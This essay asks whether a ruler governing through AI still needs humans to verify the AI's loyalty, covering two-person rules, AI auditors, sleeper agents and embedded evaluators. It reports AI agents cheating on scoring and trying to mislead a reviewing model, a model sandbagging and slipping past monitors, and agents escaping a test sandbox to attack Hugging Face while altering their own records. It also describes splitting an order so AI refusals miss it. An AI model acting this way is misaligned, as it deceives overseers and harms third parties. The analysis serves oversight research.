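The best-known example of a second person stopping a disaster comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, and its captain reportedly prepared to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard and had enough standing to argue, talked him out of it, according to another officer on the submarine. Historians dispute how close the captain came to firing.

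Colleagues with less standing often give way. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his takeoff while another airliner was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other plane was clear, the captain said it was, and the engineer let the matter drop. The collision killed 583 people. Colleagues can also collude. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom base in Montana had been involved in cheating on their proficiency tests. The two-person rule depends on officers like these, though cheating on a test is much less serious than conspiring to launch a missile.

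A leader can also replace colleagues who refuse. In October 1973 Nixon wanted to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the third in line dismissed Cox. The refusals still mattered, because the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned ten months later. If a mayor could choose her own second approver, as the head of a company might, the approver would add little protection unless a dismissal was equally public.

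If the mayor and her deputy rely on the same AI adviser, they are in much the same position as Christiano's ten copies. The deputy would be a better safeguard with a different AI system, or with time to ask drivers and nurses before reading the briefing.

### A second person's veto or an AI that refuses

An AI system that refuses improper orders avoids several of these failures. It can be present for every order, and it has no career to protect or family that others could threaten. It can also work where no human could keep up, such as among the 30,000 agents in the earlier example.

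But identical copies of an AI share the same weaknesses. A mayor who finds a lie that gets one copy to cooperate can use it on all of them, whereas a lie that fools one human clerk may not fool the next. She can also split an improper order into parts that look harmless. For example, one agent could cut the power to a building, another could send buses to its doors, and a third could close the road, without any of them knowing that the purpose is to arrest the city council. Christiano's protection, which shows each AI only ten words at a time, makes this worse because the AI cannot recognize what an order is for.

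The AI can also be wrong to refuse an order, for example if it mistakes a legitimate evacuation for a mass arrest, so somebody has to be able to overrule it. If the mayor can do that alone, the refusal only delays her, and if nobody can, the AI has the final say on that order. A human colleague's veto has the same problem, but people can question the colleague in public, vote them out or take them to court.

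The most serious weakness is that whoever controls an AI system's training can change what it refuses to do. A mayor who can retrain her systems, or buy others that will comply, can get rid of an objection more quietly than Nixon got rid of Cox, because no one resigns in protest. Anthropic's instruction that Claude should refuse to help anyone seize extreme power therefore protects people only from those who cannot retrain Claude or switch to another model.

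For rare decisions that can wait, a second person with a veto probably protects better than an AI that refuses, as long as someone other than the mayor appoints that person and they have their own sources of information. The AI would be more useful against large numbers of small abuses, which no person could review. The second person's most valuable veto might be over changes to the AI, since the mayor could not then train the refusals away without their consent. They would have to be able to tell what a change had done to the AI.

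## Whether a ruler needs other people to confirm that the AI obeys

The mayor needs to know what a change has done to her AI systems as much as any second approver does. She gives an order, the systems report that they have carried it out, and she has to decide whether to believe them. This leads to the strongest remaining argument for human lieutenants, because it holds even if AI can do all the work of soldiers and clerks:

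1. A ruler who governs through AI needs the systems to obey in situations that have not happened yet, such as an attempted coup.
2. Years of good service don't settle this, because a system that would disobey in a crisis may behave perfectly until one comes.
3. Somebody therefore has to look for faults in advance, by examining the systems' training data, code and internal workings and by staging realistic crises, and then repair whatever they find.
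4. One person has neither the time nor the skill to do this.
5. So the ruler depends on people who can, and those people may refuse, leave or lie.

Forethought, which fears AI workforces loyal to a single leader, also gives a reason to believe the second step. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", demonstration systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. Hidden loyalties could be very hard to detect, especially when the developer's technology is well ahead of the inspectors'. A ruler who buys AI from a company would have the same difficulty detecting them.

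The argument applies only to a cautious ruler, since a reckless one could use the AI without confirming that it obeys. Rulers have never been certain of their generals' loyalty either, and have made do with informers and rival security services. But generals usually betray a ruler one at a time, while a fault in an AI system is present in every copy.

### Whether AI auditors can do the inspecting

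A ruler can use other AI systems, rather than people, to inspect the AI. These auditors can read far more records than people can, and they have no political ambitions of their own if their training went well. But the ruler still has to know that they are honest, and the same question would arise for a second set of auditors checking the first.

Programmers have faced a version of this problem for decades. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how to rig a compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The rigged compiler added a secret back door to one program and copied its own rigging into every new version of the compiler. Someone who read all the source code would find nothing wrong. David Wheeler later worked out a test that rebuilds the compiler with a second, unrelated one and compares the results.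 The rigging escapes notice only if both compilers have it.

The same idea applies to AI auditors. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the mayor's system is disloyal. An honest auditor catches a disloyal system 90% of the time and never accuses a loyal one. Each auditor has a 10% chance of being compromised, and a compromised auditor passes every system.

| Who inspects the system | Chance that a disloyal system passes | Chance that a system that passed is disloyal |
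|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 10% |
| One auditor | 19% | 2.1% |
| Two copies of one auditor | 10.9% | 1.2% |
| Two unrelated auditors | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| An auditor that is compromised whenever the system is | 100% | 10% |

Adding copies of the same auditor would never bring the last figure below 1.1%, because one compromise affects them all. The bottom row is the most worrying because it describes what could happen if one company trained both the system and its auditor, or if the system helped build the auditor. In that case the mayor would learn nothing from a clean report.

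The auditors in the table don't have to be human. People have an advantage because nobody trained them alongside the system, but AI auditors from rival developers might share few enough weaknesses to do as well. The mayor would still need to confirm that the AI auditors were unrelated and that nobody had tampered with them before they reached her. This is much less work than inspecting everything herself, but it requires either somebody she trusts or more technical skill than most rulers have.

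### AI that repairs AI

The argument for lieutenants also assumes that only people can make the repairs. The best recent evidence against this is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who worked in a research program run by Anthropic. It covers ten kinds of alignment failure, meaning behavior that developers don't want, such as deceiving users, flattering them or seeking power.

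For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five public tests. Another copy of Claude read the code first and blocked methods that used test questions or copied a stronger model's answers. The researchers kept one test hidden from the agents and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

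The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. Methods also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that reduced several such failures with little human involvement.

The human comparison group was 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written about one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

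Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals, and Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best proposal. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas as the agents did, so Anthropic does not treat the result as a direct comparison. Chen and colleagues note that luck inflated the agents' score because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

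Anthropic also cautions that the tests are only proxies for real-world behavior, and that the researchers didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Methods that passed may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. Some measured damage also got through because the samples were small. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

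In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The corrections closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the full training Anthropic gave the released version. So a ruler might use a system she already trusts to repair a newer one that she doesn't.

However, the agents could improve only what the tests measured. People had chosen the ten failures and checked each test by hand, reading about 25 of its questions and 25 answers. A test of flattery would not reveal a hidden loyalty that waits for a coup. Chen and colleagues list failures that have no test as the first problem still to solve.

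A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Eight of the 39 involved attempts to mislead the reviewing AI. The researchers reported none of the 39. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so a weakness in that model could have affected every stage. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models.

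### Reasoning that gives less away

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it is the closest thing to an inspection that a ruler without technical training could do alone. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that this check had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

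These findings come mostly from tests where people told the model to hide. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol does, and saw no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. A fall in flags is less reassuring, though, when a model has become better at avoiding notice.

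In November OpenAI wrote that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, and the trend may continue. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its processing before it writes anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

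If the ruler can no longer learn much from a model's written reasoning, she needs people or AI systems that can examine its internal workings. This strengthens the argument for specialists, provided they can do this. OpenAI concluded from Astra that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows that a company can employ specialists and still not know what its AI is doing. OpenAI was testing how well some of its agents could hack when they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main events, as told by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, were these:

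| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 8 | The main part of the agents' activity began. |
| July 11–13 | The attack reached its height. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an AI agent, but didn't know whose agent it was. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity. |
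| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. |
| July 21 | OpenAI said so publicly. |

OpenAI admitted that it could have responded faster to some early signals. It deactivated the unreleased model that had led the attack and restricted access to it, and says it has since improved its monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI called in, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents put most of their effort into fooling the program that scored their test, and altered records of their own actions to do it.

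Employing experts was not enough, but the incident does not show that a ruler could manage without them, since a lone mayor would have been reading the altered records herself. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team and its AI agents stopped the attack. The alert on July 19 counts in favor of automated monitoring, although it came six days after the attack peaked. The attacking agents lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, because the test was meant to measure their full hacking ability.

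The victim detected the attack before the company that ran the agents did. A ruler would lose this source of information if the people her systems harmed were too frightened to complain.

### Outsiders inside AI companies

External evaluators used to test models mainly shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, and many risks depend on how the company runs and monitors its models. Apollo, which checks whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, therefore wants evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, and hopes to do some of this work itself.

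In October 2026 Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or would help attackers. Evaluators can see the evidence and report their conclusions.

A ruler who answers to nobody needs to be convinced that the AI obeys, but she doesn't need to convince the public, so this reason doesn't apply to her. The practice is better evidence that outsiders notice things insiders miss, which would matter to her.

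The arrangements are still weak. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that they are voluntary and that the companies largely decide what evaluators see. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which was already its business partner. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the practice may achieve little if the findings don't influence a company's decisions.

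### Whether loyal AI makes a ruler less secure

*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that AI would make authoritarian rulers less secure because its loyalty isn't real and they can't punish it. It adds that any state's systems are open to attack from abroad, including by other AI agents, so a foreign power might take over the ruler's systems even if they started out loyal.

The point about loyalty seems weak, because a ruler needs obedience and may not care what produces it. The risk of attack is more serious. Hackers could take over a ruler's systems after she has confirmed that they obey, so she needs continual inspection. Security specialists who inspect the systems would keep some power over her for as long as she rules, while using AI to inspect them would give attackers one more system to corrupt.

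### What inspectors can do without a vote

Suppose the mayor has replaced all her staff except the engineers who inspect and repair her AI. She alone decides what the city does. The engineers still have four ways to influence her:

- They can advise her that a warning is serious, and she can ignore them.
- They can repair a fault, or bargain over the repair if nobody else can do it.
- They can refuse to work. This hurts her quickly if the systems fail within days without them, and hardly at all if the systems run for years.
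- They can sabotage the systems, or secretly make the systems obey them instead.

Engineers who confirm that the AI obeys do not thereby gain a formal share in decisions. A colleague with a veto can openly stop one order, such as the arrest of the city council, without disrupting services such as the buses. The engineers might have to break something or lie to stop the same order. They might not even know about it, because they can test obedience with harmless practice orders. If they do this testing well, they make an abusive ruler's power more reliable.

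Sabotage is the engineers' strongest weapon, but it doesn't reliably protect the public. A group of engineers who took control of the systems could be worse than the mayor. The threat they pose also gives her a strong reason to replace them with AI as soon as she can.

The ruler might also dismiss inspectors who share their findings with outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

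### How few people would be enough

A mayor who couldn't inspect the AI herself and had only one engineer would have to take that engineer's word that it obeyed. With two engineers who worked separately, she could compare their reports, but she would need a third if they disagreed. Allowing for illness and resignations, the minimum might be about five people, provided that they didn't collude and that AI did most of the work. This is a guess, but five is far fewer than the thousands of officers and officials a ruler used to need.

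Recent evidence suggests that a few people can do useful work but cannot carry out a full inspection. METR's team at Anthropic has six members. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. METR and Redwood needed 91 pages to report on one week of the July incident, even though OpenAI had already told them where to look.

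A government would probably use many different AI systems, so it might need more inspectors than a company does. But a small group could concentrate on the few systems that control weapons, money and the training of other AI, and leave the rest, such as those that run buses, to automated checks.

A ruler could buy off five engineers as cheaply as any other small coalition, so they would limit the ruler only if they were hard to replace and willing to refuse.

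### A test of whether one person could manage alone

Researchers could test the lieutenants argument directly with a contest like the one in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), in which four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not.

To test whether a ruler needs other people to confirm that the AI obeys, the researchers would plant secret loyalties in some of a large set of AI systems and leave the rest clean. People without technical training would inspect the systems using only AI auditors from several developers, and teams of specialists would inspect the same systems with the same auditors. The researchers would also have corrupted some of the auditors. They would count missed loyalties and false accusations, and check whether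 the repairs lasted through further training. The inspected systems would have to be at least as capable as the auditors, since a ruler will usually want the newest AI.

If the lone inspectors did as well as the specialists and missed almost no planted loyalties, the argument for human lieutenants would lose its main premise. The trial would have to be large, because even an inspector who caught 299 planted loyalties in a row could be only 95% confident of a miss rate below 1%, which is still high for an army. If specialists kept finding loyalties that the lone inspectors had missed, a cautious ruler would still need specialists.

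Such a trial could cover only the kinds of disloyalty that researchers think to plant. Records of real incidents would help cover other kinds, especially if they showed whether AI monitors, staff or outsiders noticed each problem first. A ruler relying on the results would also have to know that her own systems and auditors matched the tested ones, and somebody else would have to check that unless she could do it herself.
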